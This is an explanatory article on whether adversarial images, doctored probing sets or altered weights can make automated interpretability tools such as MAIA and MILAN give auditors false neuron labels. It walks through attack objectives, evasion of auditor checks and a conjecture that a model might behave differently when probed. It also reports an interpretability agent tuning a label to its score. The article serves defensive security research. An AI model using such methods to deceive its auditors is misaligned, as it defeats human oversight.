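# Can adversarial images corrupt automated interpretability pipelines?

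## How one model is used to explain another

Automated interpretability uses one AI model to describe, in plain language, what the internal parts of another respond to. Researchers turned to it because training, not a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers in a neural network, so nobody can look up what a given part is for. For models that process pictures, the descriptions are usually based on pictures too. This raises the security question of whether someone could make a description false by preparing images or altering the model under study.

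A vision model turns an image into a grid of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. One unit in a layer is a neuron, and the number it produces for an image is its activation. Some neurons respond to recognizable things. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) show one that detects table lamps in a network for classifying places, and another that detects bicycle wheels in a network for classifying objects. "Feature" is a broader term that covers neurons, channels (the same detector applied at every position in the image) and directions (weighted combinations of many neurons). In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count anything as a feature if it yields a single number for each input and could have a meaning of its own. They consider a description good if it lets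 a person predict which inputs make that number high.

Single neurons are hard to label because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) mentions one that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations with a few features from a very large set. Zhang, Shen and colleagues used one with 131,072 features for a single layer, which is too many for people to label. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) collected 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons, from three people per neuron, to build the labeling method MILAN. At that rate, the single layer would need nearly 400,000 descriptions.

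Using one model to explain another took hold with text. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. The paper reports that most of the descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about a third of one percent, reached 0.8 out of 1. GPT-2 was the subject model, the one whose features need explaining, and GPT-4 was the explainer model.

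### One neuron, four steps

Take an invented neuron in an image classifier that responds to buses. Nobody knows this yet.

The pipeline first runs a collection of images, called the probing set, through the subject model and records the neuron's activation on each. Suppose the set has eight photographs, with activations in parentheses: a double-decker bus (9.1), a school bus (8.7), a coach on a highway (8.2), a tram (4.0), a truck (3.1), an empty bus shelter (1.2), a cat (0.1) and a bowl of fruit (0.0). Real probing sets are far larger; Zhang and colleagues used 46,684 images. A real feature also has an activation at each position in the image, and most pipelines average these into one number.

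Next, the pipeline picks the exemplars, the images with the highest activations. If it keeps three, it takes the three bus images and drops the rest. Zhang and colleagues keep five, so their explainer model gets roughly one image in nine thousand, while MILAN keeps fifteen.

The pipeline then gives the exemplars to the explainer model and asks it to name what they have in common, and the model writes "buses". Pipelines differ in what they give the explainer. Zhang and colleagues black out every patch of the image except those where the feature is most active. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the explainer only text, in the form of captions of image patches, each with an activation from 0 to 10.

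This step can go wrong even without an attacker. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) describes a neuron for cartons that is labelled "cat" because cats like to sit in cartons and so appear in the exemplars. If all three buses had stood at a crowded stop, the bus neuron might have been labelled "people waiting". The paper proposes pairing each exemplar with a similar image on which the neuron's activation is below average, and asking the explainer what the exemplars have that the other images lack.

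The last step is scoring. Someone, or more often another model, predicts the neuron's activations on images from the description alone, and the pipeline compares the predictions with the real values. Oikarinen and colleagues insist that these images be separate from the ones behind the description. For the bus neuron, with a rival description alongside:

| New photograph | Actual activation | Predicted from "buses" | Predicted from "road vehicles" |
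|---|---|---|---|
| City bus | 8.9 | 9 | 9 |
| School bus | 8.4 | 9 | 9 |
| Minibus | 7.5 | 8 | 9 |
| Truck | 2.8 | 1 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 0.2 | 0 | 9 |
| Dog | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.99 for "buses" and 0.55 for "road vehicles". Another common measure is intersection over union, which is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. If an activation above 5 counts as active, "buses" gets 3/3 and "road vehicles" gets 3/5.

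A false description can score highly simply because the measure is lenient. With one popular measure, a description only has to fit the highly activating images, and both descriptions do so perfectly. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making the correct concept too narrow (deleting half its labels at random) or too broad, then checking whether the score dropped. Only five, including correlation and intersection over union, passed both tests.

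In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the same Gemma model writes the descriptions and predicts the activations for scoring. This is a further weakness because a misreading in one role seems likely to recur sometimes in the other, and the score would then not reveal it.

### Families of labeling method

*Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) describes the older methods as one general procedure: find the activation level that only a neuron's strongest responses exceed, mark the image regions where activation is above that level, and assign the neuron the concept most similar to those regions. The methods differ in how they measure similarity.

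Network Dissection matches neurons to labeled image regions in Broden, a dataset with human labels down to the pixel. A neuron counts as a bus detector if the top 0.5% of its activations overlap the pixels marked "bus" with an intersection over union above 0.04. MILAN uses a model trained on 60,000 human descriptions to caption a neuron's exemplars, the image regions that activate it most. It picks the description d that maximizes log p(d | exemplars) − log p(d), which favors wording specific to these exemplars over wording that would suit any neuron.

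*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) assigns words to neurons using CLIP, a model that places images and matching text close together in one numerical space. It measures how close each probing image is to each word in a long list, then gives the neuron the word whose closeness to the images best matches the neuron's activations on them. The method needs no labeled images and takes four minutes to process five layers of a standard classifier.

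The newest methods prompt a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, with the exemplars. Zhang and colleagues do this. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) does too, and also tests adding a feature's direction to the model's activations instead of showing it exemplars. Other systems test their own guesses, such as MAIA, an agent that experiments on vision models. In the simpler loop of *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws it, and the neuron's average activation on the drawings determines whether the concept moves up the list. This process changed one neuron's label from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

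### What an adversarial image is

An adversarial image is one designed to make a model give a wrong output. The classic kind is a photograph with a tiny change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called these changes small but "intentionally worst-case", and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that the original and altered pictures can look identical to a person. In the best-known example, a classifier labels an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. A similar change can make a classifier label a school bus as an ostrich.

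To make such an image, the attacker computes how a slight change in each pixel's brightness would affect the probability of the wrong answer, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that probability, and repeats. A limit, ε, caps how much any pixel may change on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The panda's change was below 1/255, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018).

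The definition of an adversarial image does not require the change to be invisible, so it includes typographic attacks (misleading words in the picture), visual prompt injection (written instructions that the model follows instead of its user's task) and adversarial patches (small, conspicuous regions that dominate the model's response).

Calculating how to change each pixel requires the target model's parameters. Attackers without them can often design an image to fool a model they do have, then use it to fool the target. Images that fool several models are more likely to fool another. Most of this research targets classifiers, though. A labeling pipeline contains similar models, but it also averages over several exemplars and scores the result, so an image that fools a classifier may not corrupt the pipeline's output.

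### Three places where deception can enter

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, among other things. In the attacks considered here, the goal is always to make an auditor believe a false description, but the access and knowledge required depend on where in the pipeline the attacker interferes.

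The simplest way to change which images reach the explainer is to remove some from the probing set. Deleting the three buses from the set above leaves a tram, a truck and a bus shelter as the exemplars, from which even an explainer that works correctly might write "street scenes". Anyone who controls the image folder can do this. A subtler method keeps the buses but perturbs the photographs so that the neuron's activations change. This requires either the subject model's parameters, which its developer has, or a perturbation that transfers from another model.

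Srivastava and colleagues explain why an attacker may well have access to the folder of probing images. They imagine an auditor who looks for neurons that respond to particular skin colors. The auditor can't collect new images for every task and so relies on probing data from the company under audit. The developer of a biased model therefore has a reason to doctor that data. They also mention people who could tamper with the data as it crosses a network or through hidden access to the stored copy.

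The explainer can misread an exemplar even when it is genuine, meaning that the neuron really does fire on it. For example, a bus with "AMBULANCE" painted along its side might lead the explainer to describe a bus neuron as an ambulance neuron. A data supplier only needs to get such an image into the probing set and have it rank among the few that activate the neuron most. The developer can check the ranking in advance by running the model. An outsider has to guess which images will rank highly, but this is easy for a bus neuron once they suspect it exists. Painted words require no knowledge of the explainer's parameters, whereas an invisible perturbation must either be computed from those parameters or transfer from another model. Some explainers are free to download, including the LLaVA model that Zhang and colleagues use.

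A developer who can change the subject model's weights can change what its features look like without altering the images. An experiment in *Network Dissection*, which wasn't about deception, suggests that a neuron's appearance is only loosely tied to the model's behavior. Bau and colleagues rotated one layer's activations, making each new neuron a random mixture of the old ones, and noted that undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%. Rotation alone probably wouldn't hinder a sparse autoencoder, which searches for directions whether or not they align with individual neurons, but retraining gives a developer much more freedom than rotation does.

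In principle, the subject model could also mislead the auditor. Its computations produce every activation the auditor records, so a model that could distinguish a probing run from ordinary use might respond differently in each, without outside help or access to the auditor's files. This is conjecture, and it is far-fetched for a plain image classifier.

The explainer and the subject can be parts of the same model, so there isn't always a boundary between them to defend. By default, Ferrando and colleagues have a vision-language model explain the features of its own image encoder, the part that processes pictures. Whoever trained that model has influenced both the explainer and the features it explains.

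Scoring can catch some of this, depending on where its images come from. If the supplier who removed the buses also supplies the scoring photographs, the description "street scenes" may score well. Ferrando and colleagues include a score based on images that a generator produces from the description, so much of the test no longer depends on the supplier. The subject model still produces the activations for those images, so a developer who has altered its weights can influence the score.

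## MAIA, an agent that experiments on vision models

Most labeling methods describe a neuron after looking at its exemplars once. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, a system from MIT that runs experiments first. MAIA is built around GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model. A user gives it a task, such as describing unit 122 in layer 4 of an image classifier. GPT-4V lists hypotheses about what activates the unit, writes a short Python program to test them, and examines the resulting images and activations. It then revises its list and writes another program. When it is confident in a hypothesis, it outputs a description and a short label.

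A single-pass explainer can't recover from misleading exemplars, but MAIA might, because it can generate images that no attacker has altered. However, it handles images at several points, and an early mistake can affect everything it does afterwards.

### The tools, and what an adversarial image could do to each

MAIA often begins with its exemplar tool. The tool runs the validation set of ImageNet, a public collection of labeled photographs, through the model being studied and returns the 15 images that activate the neuron most. A mask darkens each image outside the region where the neuron is most active. A photograph containing false words could suggest the wrong concept, and a perturbed photograph could reach the top 15 without showing anything the neuron normally responds to. The mask would dim words in a corner that the neuron ignores, but not "AMBULANCE" on the side of a bus if the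 neuron responds to the bus.

MAIA's main chance to correct such an error is to generate new images. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, produces whatever GPT-4V requests. If the painted buses had led MAIA to hypothesize that the neuron detects ambulances, it could generate some ambulances and a plain city bus, and the neuron would activate more strongly on the bus. An outsider can't easily insert an image at this step. But MAIA's hypotheses determine which images it requests, so if they only involve ambulances, it may never generate a bus.

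Two of MAIA's instructions could also weaken this correction. Under its prompt, MAIA should update its hypotheses only if activations are higher than in previous experiments. The exemplar tool can also set a threshold, and when activations fall below it, the log includes an instruction to keep experimenting. Both instructions make sense for unaltered images, since a weak response suggests that MAIA hasn't found the right concept yet. But suppose an attacker perturbs the exemplars until they produce activations of 20, when no ordinary picture of a bus exceeds 9. Every ordinary picture would then fall short, and if MAIA followed the prompt literally, it would have no reason to abandon its first guess. It is unknown whether GPT-4V would follow the rule that literally.

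The editing tool changes one thing in a picture, such as replacing a dog with a lion, to see whether the activation changes too. MAIA's documentation describes it as editing pictures generated from text, which would keep doctored exemplars out of these experiments. SAIA, a successor built partly at the same lab (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*), can edit the exemplars themselves. This lets a doctored photograph into later experiments, but it also lets the agent repaint the side of the bus and find that the lettering didn't affect the neuron's activation. Neither tool is fully reliable even without an attacker. The editor struggles with unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase, and Rott Shaham and colleagues report that such failures sometimes lead MAIA to a wrong answer.

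To limit confirmation bias, MAIA can ask a new instance of GPT-4V what images depict or have in common, without giving it the hypotheses. The new instance is the same model as the agent, so it would probably repeat any misreading. A model from a different developer would be a better check. Written instructions in an image pose a further risk, because the new instance's answer goes back to an agent whose code the system then executes.

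The log carries results from one experiment to the next, and MAIA loses whatever it doesn't record. An image can't alter the log directly, but if MAIA logs a false summary of the exemplars, that summary remains as evidence in every later round. The prompt allows MAIA to repeat an experiment when it is unsure, but repeating it on the same doctored photographs would probably give the same false result.

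### Fifteen images out of 50,000

MAIA's first evidence about a neuron is 15 of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, or 0.03%. An attacker needs to control only those 15 to control this evidence.

An attacker who altered 15 photographs at random could expect to hit only 15 × 0.0003 = 0.0045 exemplars. The attacker therefore has to know which photographs will rank highest, as a developer can, or raise the activations of other photographs until they outrank the rest.

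Each neuron has its own exemplars, so disguising more neurons takes more photographs. A hundred neurons could require 1,500 photographs, or 3% of the set. A layer of 2,000 neurons could require 30,000, or 60%, if no two neurons shared a photograph. The attack is therefore better suited to a developer with a few neurons to hide than to one who wants to disguise a whole model.

An auditor could also detect tampering with ImageNet by downloading a fresh copy and comparing the files. That check isn't possible if the subject model is for chest X-rays, for example, and the developer owns the only suitable images. The auditor could then drop the exemplars and rely on generated pictures. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA with exemplars alone and with generated pictures alone, and both versions worked, though neither matched the full system. A generator would probably draw X-rays less well than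 buses, so performance could drop more with X-rays.

### How well MAIA labels neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units in each of three vision models: ResNet-152, DINO and the image encoder of a CLIP model. They compared it with MILAN, which captions the exemplars without experimenting, and with eight human researchers who used MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of the units. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and seven for neutral pictures, so the three descriptions of a unit produced a pool of 42 prompts. Another instance of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts from the pool that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst, and an image generator made pictures from them.

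For ResNet-152, pictures that fitted MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 3.50, compared with 2.99 for MILAN's labels and 4.15 for the researchers' labels. Pictures that didn't fit the labels averaged between 1.3 and 1.5 in all three cases. For CLIP, pictures that fitted MAIA's labels averaged 3.41, slightly more than the 3.29 for the researchers' labels.

Nobody knows for certain what a real neuron responds to, so the team also built 85 synthetic neurons from an object detector. Some responded to a single concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges who saw the true answer preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the researchers' own label 53% of the time.

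These results come from non-adversarial images. Even so, Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs human supervision because it is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples. In one run, it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any exemplar had, then stopped and gave a label specific to that picture. This suggests that an attacker could determine a neuron's label with one image that produces an extreme activation. Rott Shaham and colleagues also caution that MAIA's failure to find a problem doesn't show that there is none.

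In another experiment, MAIA examined 50 neurons in a dog-breed classifier that had learned to rely on backgrounds, and picked out 22 that seemed to respond to the dogs themselves. A classifier using only those 22 was 83.7% accurate on dogs in unfamiliar settings, up from 73.1% for the original. If developers repair models this way, false evidence about a neuron could lead them to keep a harmful dependence like the one on backgrounds.

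MAIA is still in use. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) used it to name the concepts in small, inspectable classifiers. MAIA named one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the images that activated it seemed to show a chainsaw handle. The researchers recommend that a person check the names before anyone deploys such a classifier.

### Would new pictures expose a false label?

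Experiments should expose a label that is completely wrong. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test each proposed label by generating pictures of it and counting how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probing images. Exemplars for one neuron had suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the first activated it 26% of the time and pictures of the second 98%, so the method would reject the beard label. But the test depends on the image generator. The average activation rate was 75% for a model trained on satellite photographs, against 84% for a model trained on ordinary scenes, partly because the generated pictures looked little like real aerial views.

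A label that is true but incomplete is much harder to catch. Imagine a security-camera classifier with a neuron that responds equally to knives and to hooded tops. An auditor would want to know about the hoods. The developer removes photographs of hooded people from the probing set, the remaining exemplars all show knives, and the agent writes "knives". The auditor then generates seven pictures that fit the label and seven neutral ones, such as a red bus and a field of flowers. With invented activations:

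| Label | Mean activation, fitting pictures | Mean activation, neutral pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bicycles" (wrong) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "knives" (incomplete) | 8.8 | 0.2 | 8.6 |
| "knives or hooded tops" (complete) | 8.7 | 0.2 | 8.5 |

The test eliminates "bicycles" but can't distinguish between the other two labels, and the incomplete one even does slightly better here. The label "knives" wouldn't prompt anyone to draw a hood, though one might appear in a neutral picture by accident. If 3% of neutral pictures contained a hood, the chance of at least one among seven would be 1 − 0.97⁷, or about 19%. Even if one did appear, the neutral average would rise only to about 1.4, and "knives" would still pass easily.

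Oikarinen and colleagues class MAIA's score as closely related to the mean activation difference, the measure in the last column, which fails their test for labels that are too narrow. They attribute the failure to the fact that such methods count only pictures generated from the label as examples of the concept. They suggest using generated pictures to measure precision (the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron) and existing images to measure recall (the share of activating images that fit the label). Suppose 1,000 real photographs include 20 with knives and 30 others with hooded tops, and only these 50 activate the neuron. The label "knives" then has a precision of 100% but a recall of 40% (20/50).

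The remedy fails if the developer also supplies these 1,000 photographs and removes the 30 hooded ones, because recall then rises to 20/20 and "knives" looks perfect. Auditors therefore need real images that the developer didn't choose.

MAIA's evaluation had some protection because it pooled prompts from three sources. If the label from MILAN or a human had included the hoods, GPT-4 could have written prompts for hooded people, and those pictures could have been among the seven that fitted "knives" worst. Their high activations would have counted against that label. An auditor who runs a single labeling tool lacks this protection, and tools that all start from the same doctored exemplars may well miss the same thing.

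Experiments with SAIA suggest that the problem is real. Before SAIA finishes, it generates ten pictures that should score high if its conclusion is right and ten that should score low, and it resumes experimenting if the two groups' scores aren't far enough apart. Li and colleagues built five detectors that gave high scores when either of two attributes was present, such as a bench detector that favored benches that were wooden or on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in one of the five, and a MAIA-style agent found both in none. For the bench detector, SAIA settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". In another five detectors, which required both attributes, SAIA found both in four and the MAIA-style agent found both in none. Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stops too early in the either-or cases, once it has found one attribute. Five detectors of each kind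 is a small sample, but the agents missed attributes that nobody was trying to hide.

### What later agents show about trusting the results

Other researchers have extended the approach beyond vision models. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies a similar cycle of hypotheses and tests to neurons in the monkey visual system, using computer models in place of the living cells. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes InterpAgent, which finds and explains sparse-autoencoder features in language models.

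Greater autonomy hasn't always produced better labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in the SPAR research program, built an agent to explain language-model features and compared it with Delphi, a standard tool that labels them in one pass. On 27 features, the agent scored 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%, while careful descriptions by human experts scored only 67.6%. One expert wrote that a feature responded to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", which scored 59% on a test of which sentences activate the feature. Delphi's simpler label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. On one feature, the agent tried 45 rewordings to gain two percentage points, without investigating further. An agent that can see its score may settle for a label that scores well, even if the label is incomplete.

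Comparing an agent's answers with published research has different problems. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six problems that human researchers had already studied. Each involved a circuit, a group of components in a language model that together perform a task. The agent had to say what each component did, and its answers often agreed with the published ones. But when the team asked Claude about one well-known circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the components and their roles from memory. For some other tasks, it could guess a plausible answer from the task alone.

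The published answers weren't always a reliable standard either. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but the agent disagreed and may have been right. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 text samples and found that the component attended most to the previous word or fragment in only 42% of cases.

Both problems would complicate a test of whether an agent can withstand tampering. An agent that remembered the right answer might give it even after someone had tampered with the evidence, and so seem more robust than it would be on a new model. If the reference answer were doubtful, a change in the label wouldn't necessarily be an error. Synthetic neurons like those Rott Shaham and colleagues built largely avoid the second problem, because their builders specify what each one responds to.

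To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into its experimental results. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so Claude was using the evidence. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude could still find the pattern or because it remembered the answer. This tolerance is weak evidence about adversarial images, because random errors partly cancel out, whereas an attacker would make all 15 exemplars support the same false label.

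### No published attack on an agent like MAIA

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt to mislead MAIA or a similar interpretability agent with adversarial images. The weaknesses described here are inferences from how the tools work and from mistakes the agents make on data no one has tampered with.

In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues interfered with SAIA's image generator by replacing half of the agent's prompts with blank text, so that the generator returned unrelated pictures. SAIA detected this in 80% of cases, and either ignored the pictures or changed its approach, sometimes by editing an exemplar instead. In a second test, SAIA studied a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man. The researchers changed "a person" in its prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. SAIA found the reliance on men every time, but needed more rounds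 when the generator produced mostly pictures of men, which left it few others to compare them with.

These results are encouraging, but an unrelated picture is easy to spot because the agent can compare it with what it requested. The agent has no such reference for exemplars, and an attacker would choose ones that looked plausible.

Two other papers study similar attacks. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) shows that imperceptible perturbations can redirect the heatmaps that indicate which parts of an image CLIP relies on, without changing its prediction. This attack targets an explanation, but it doesn't involve an agent. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) considers prompt injection against a language model acting as an explainer. The attacker controls only a text field naming the source of each observation,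 and the planted text reaches the explainer along with the data. This attack does target an explainer, but it uses text instead of images.

Researchers could run a simple, direct test by replacing one of the exemplars for each of MAIA's synthetic neurons with an adversarial image, then two, and so on up to 15, and recording when the label becomes false and how often later experiments correct it. They could test the either-or neurons separately, because an incomplete label is most likely to go uncorrected there.

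## Invisible changes to the probing images

Srivastava and colleagues attacked Network Dissection and MILAN, two methods that label neurons in a single pass, but agents like MAIA remain untested. The researchers made changes to photographs in the probing set that were too small for a person to notice, then counted how many labels changed. The neurons came from two image classifiers, VGG16 trained to recognize places and ResNet50 trained on ImageNet.

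### From activations to a label

Both methods follow the general procedure described earlier. A threshold T picks out a small, fixed share of the neuron's activations across the probing set. A mask M(x) is 1 at the pixels of image x where the activation is at least T and 0 elsewhere. The label is the concept that best matches the masked regions:

label = the concept c that maximizes sim({x, M(x)}, c)

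The similarity measure, sim, is intersection over union in Network Dissection and a difference in log probabilities in MILAN.

The threshold is relative, so the mask covers about the same share of pixels however weak the activations are. Suppose a probing set has only 1,000 positions, and the mask covers the five with the highest activations. Five positions show buses and have an activation of 9, five show beds and have an activation of 2, and the rest have an activation of 1. The mask covers the buses. If an attacker lowers the bus activations to 3 and raises the bed activations to 4, the mask covers the beds, even though the neuron responds to them less than half as strongly as it used to respond to buses.

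### What the attack optimizes

An attacker would ideally search for the smallest change that flips the label. That is hard to do directly, because the label jumps from one concept to another instead of changing smoothly. Srivastava and colleagues substituted a smoother goal. Let A(c, x) be the neuron's average activation over the pixels of image x that show concept c. For each image, the attack looks for a perturbation δ that will

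minimize A(true concept, x + δ) − A(target concept, x + δ), with no pixel changing by more than ε.

The attack lowers the neuron's activation on images of buses and raises it on images of beds. It uses the repeated small steps described earlier for fooling classifiers, but chooses each step to change one neuron's activation instead of the probability of a wrong class.

An objective that only lowered activation on the true concept changed 54% of Network Dissection's labels in VGG16's last convolutional layer at ε = 4/255. Adding a term that raised activation on a randomly chosen concept increased this to 96%.

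The similarity function doesn't appear in the objective, so the attacker doesn't need to know which labeling method the auditor will use. The attacker also needs to alter only a small share of the images, because the average A is computed only over images that contain the concept. Most concepts appear in under 5% of the probing set, so altering fewer than 10% of the images is enough to cover two concepts.

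The attacker does need to know which pixels show a bus, information that Network Dissection's dataset includes. To attack without it, the team used the neuron's own masks from a run on clean images, which limits the targets to concepts that some neuron in the network already has as its label. This version was weaker. The paper's main text gives its success rate in the higher layers as more than 60%, but the appendix table shows 46% at best, compared with 96% for the version with pixel labels.

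### Unit 191, from buses to beds

Unit 191 in VGG16's last convolutional layer responds to buses, and both methods label it correctly on clean images. To change Network Dissection's label, the attack altered 2,532 of the 63,296 probing images, or 4%. At ε = 2/255, the unit's overlap with buses fell to 0.10. At ε = 3/255, the label changed to "bed" with an overlap of 0.17, which is well above Network Dissection's cutoff of 0.04, so the false label would look credible.

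Altering 800 of 36,500 images (2.2%) at the same ε changed MILAN's description from "buses" to "beds". A change of 3/255 is three brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so the attacker can save the altered photographs and send them to someone else.

MILAN's probing images were the classifier's validation set, so an auditor might look for tampering by checking whether the classifier's accuracy on them had dropped. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, which is unsurprising because altering 2.2% of the images can't lower it by more than 2.2 points, even if the classifier gets every altered image wrong. Checking accuracy on the bus and bed photographs alone would be more sensitive, but the auditor would have to suspect those two categories first.

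### How many labels change

Random noise can change labels even without an attacker. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 (about five brightness steps) to every image changed 29% of MILAN's labels in VGG16's last layer, but only 6% of Network Dissection's. Adding the same noise to a fifth of the images changed 11% and 1%, respectively. MILAN is probably more fragile because it relies on a few exemplars, so a small change at the top of the ranking changes which images it captions. Network Dissection adds up overlaps across the whole image set and chooses labels from a fixed list.

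Designed perturbations did far more damage. For Network Dissection, the percentage of labels changed was:

| Layer | Any new label, ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | Chosen label, ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, second to last | 57 | 96 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 47 |
| VGG16, last | 71 | 96 | 96 | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| ResNet50, second to last | 75 | 99 | 99 | 4 | 28 | 46 |
| ResNet50, last | 79 | 99 | 99 | 3 | 23 | 32 |

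The table shows only the higher layers that the team tested. The first layer tested in VGG16 was more resistant, with 55% of labels changing at ε = 6/255.

The attack can therefore easily give a neuron a wrong label, but it usually fails to plant a chosen one. It planted the chosen label more than half the time only in VGG16's last layer at the largest ε. The rates for this layer are all multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the attack covered about 51 of its 512 neurons. With a sample that small, the measured 57% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from the low forties to about 70%. The rate near 96% is much less uncertain.

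Which rate matters depends on what the attacker wants. A developer who wants to hide one embarrassing neuron can accept any harmless label, so the higher rate is closer to the one that matters. The lower rate matters if the attacker wants the auditor to believe something specific about the model.

Some kinds of label were also harder to change than others. In VGG16, the attack changed every label that named an object, a part of an object, a scene or a material, but a smaller share of those that named a texture or a color. This is probably because a few brightness steps barely alter a color, whereas an object detector's response depends on many layers of computation, through which a small change can grow. This complicates the paper's example of an auditor looking for neurons that respond to skin color. The label of such a neuron might be harder to change than unit 191's was, unless the neuron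 is in a high layer and detects people of a certain appearance instead of a patch of color.

### When a new description is a false one

Network Dissection produces a term from a list, so a changed label is easy to count. It isn't always a serious error, since a change to a closely related term counts too. MILAN writes free text, and the team measured how far it had moved with a similarity score that equals 1 for identical descriptions. They read 500 pairs of descriptions, judged whether each pair meant the same thing, and settled on 0.642 as the cutoff below which a description counted as changed. Some of their examples:

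| Clean images | Altered images | Similarity | Counted as changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "vehicle windows" | "car windows" | 0.94 | No |
| "blue areas in pictures" | "blue skies" | 0.55 | Yes |
| "plants" | "green grass" | 0.49 | Yes |
| "a table" | "body parts" | 0.45 | Yes |
| "vertical lines" | "fencing" | 0.33 | Yes |
| "birds" | "human faces" | 0.27 | Yes |

Changing a description from "birds" to "human faces" would seriously mislead an auditor, but changing "plants" to "green grass" would hardly matter. The 29% for random noise therefore overstates how often noise makes MILAN's descriptions false, though the paper doesn't give enough examples to say by how much. The designed attack changed descriptions more than noise did. In ResNet50's last layer, the average similarity had already fallen to 0.41 at ε = 2/255.

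Planting a chosen description in MILAN worked for at most 40% of VGG16's neurons. Altering more images didn't always help, because beyond some number the perturbations began to affect a neuron's response to unrelated concepts.

### Misleading the subject model or misleading the explainer

Both labeling methods worked correctly. The perturbation changed the subject model's activations, which the methods use as evidence, so unit 191 really does respond to beds in the altered photographs. Network Dissection correctly measured the overlap between the unit's activations and the beds, and MILAN accurately captioned pictures of beds. A person looking at the same exemplars would also have written "beds". The label is false only as a description of how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs.

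An attacker could instead mislead the explainer. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows that small perturbations can make vision-language models describe a picture of a military tank as an ambulance. If such a picture were an exemplar for a neuron that detects tanks, the neuron would correctly fire on the tank, but the explainer would write "ambulances". The paper doesn't test a labeling pipeline, where the explainer would see several exemplars together.

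Running new photographs through the subject model would expose both attacks. Asking a person or a second explainer to look at the exemplars would expose the false "ambulances" label, because only the first explainer misread the tank, but it wouldn't expose the attack on unit 191. Scoring the explanations on images from the same altered set wouldn't expose that attack either, since "beds" would predict the unit's activations on those images quite well. It could catch the false "ambulances" label if a different model did the scoring and identified tanks in the images where the neuron was active.

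CLIP-Dissect is open to both attacks because it compares the neuron's activations with CLIP's judgment of what each image shows. An attacker could change CLIP's judgment without affecting the neuron. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* describes an attack that alters CLIP's heatmaps with little effect on its predictions. On ImageNet, the clean and altered heatmaps overlapped by only 0.45 to 0.55, while CLIP's class probabilities moved by no more than 0.004. As with unit 191, an auditor who monitored only the predictions would see nothing unusual.

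If the same model is both the explainer and the model being explained, as when Ferrando and colleagues have a vision-language model explain its own image encoder, a single perturbation might cause both kinds of damage. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Does the attacker need the model?

Srivastava and colleagues computed their perturbations from the subject model's parameters, which a supplier of images for a private model doesn't have.

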